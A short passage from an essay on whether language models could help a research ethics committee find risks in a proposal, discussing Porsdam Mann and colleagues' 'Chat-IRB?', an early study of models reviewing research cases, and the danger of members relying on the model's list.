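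A language model might help more if the committee asked it what could go wrong instead of what earlier committees had decided. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an early study that gave seven research cases to four language models. Each model found several ethical issues, but the models also missed important ones. Models have improved a lot since then, so the study is a poor guide to what a current model would miss. A current model could very plausibly generate questions about the student's internet connection and the missing hidden test set, which would give a committee without specialists some of the expertise it lacks.

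That is a prediction, because *Chat-IRB?* calls for pilot studies but does not report one. A model given only the form also cannot verify how the student configured the sandbox. Porsdam Mann and colleagues worry that members will think less carefully if they believe the model has already done the work. A committee could guard against this by having members write down their own concerns before they see the model's list.
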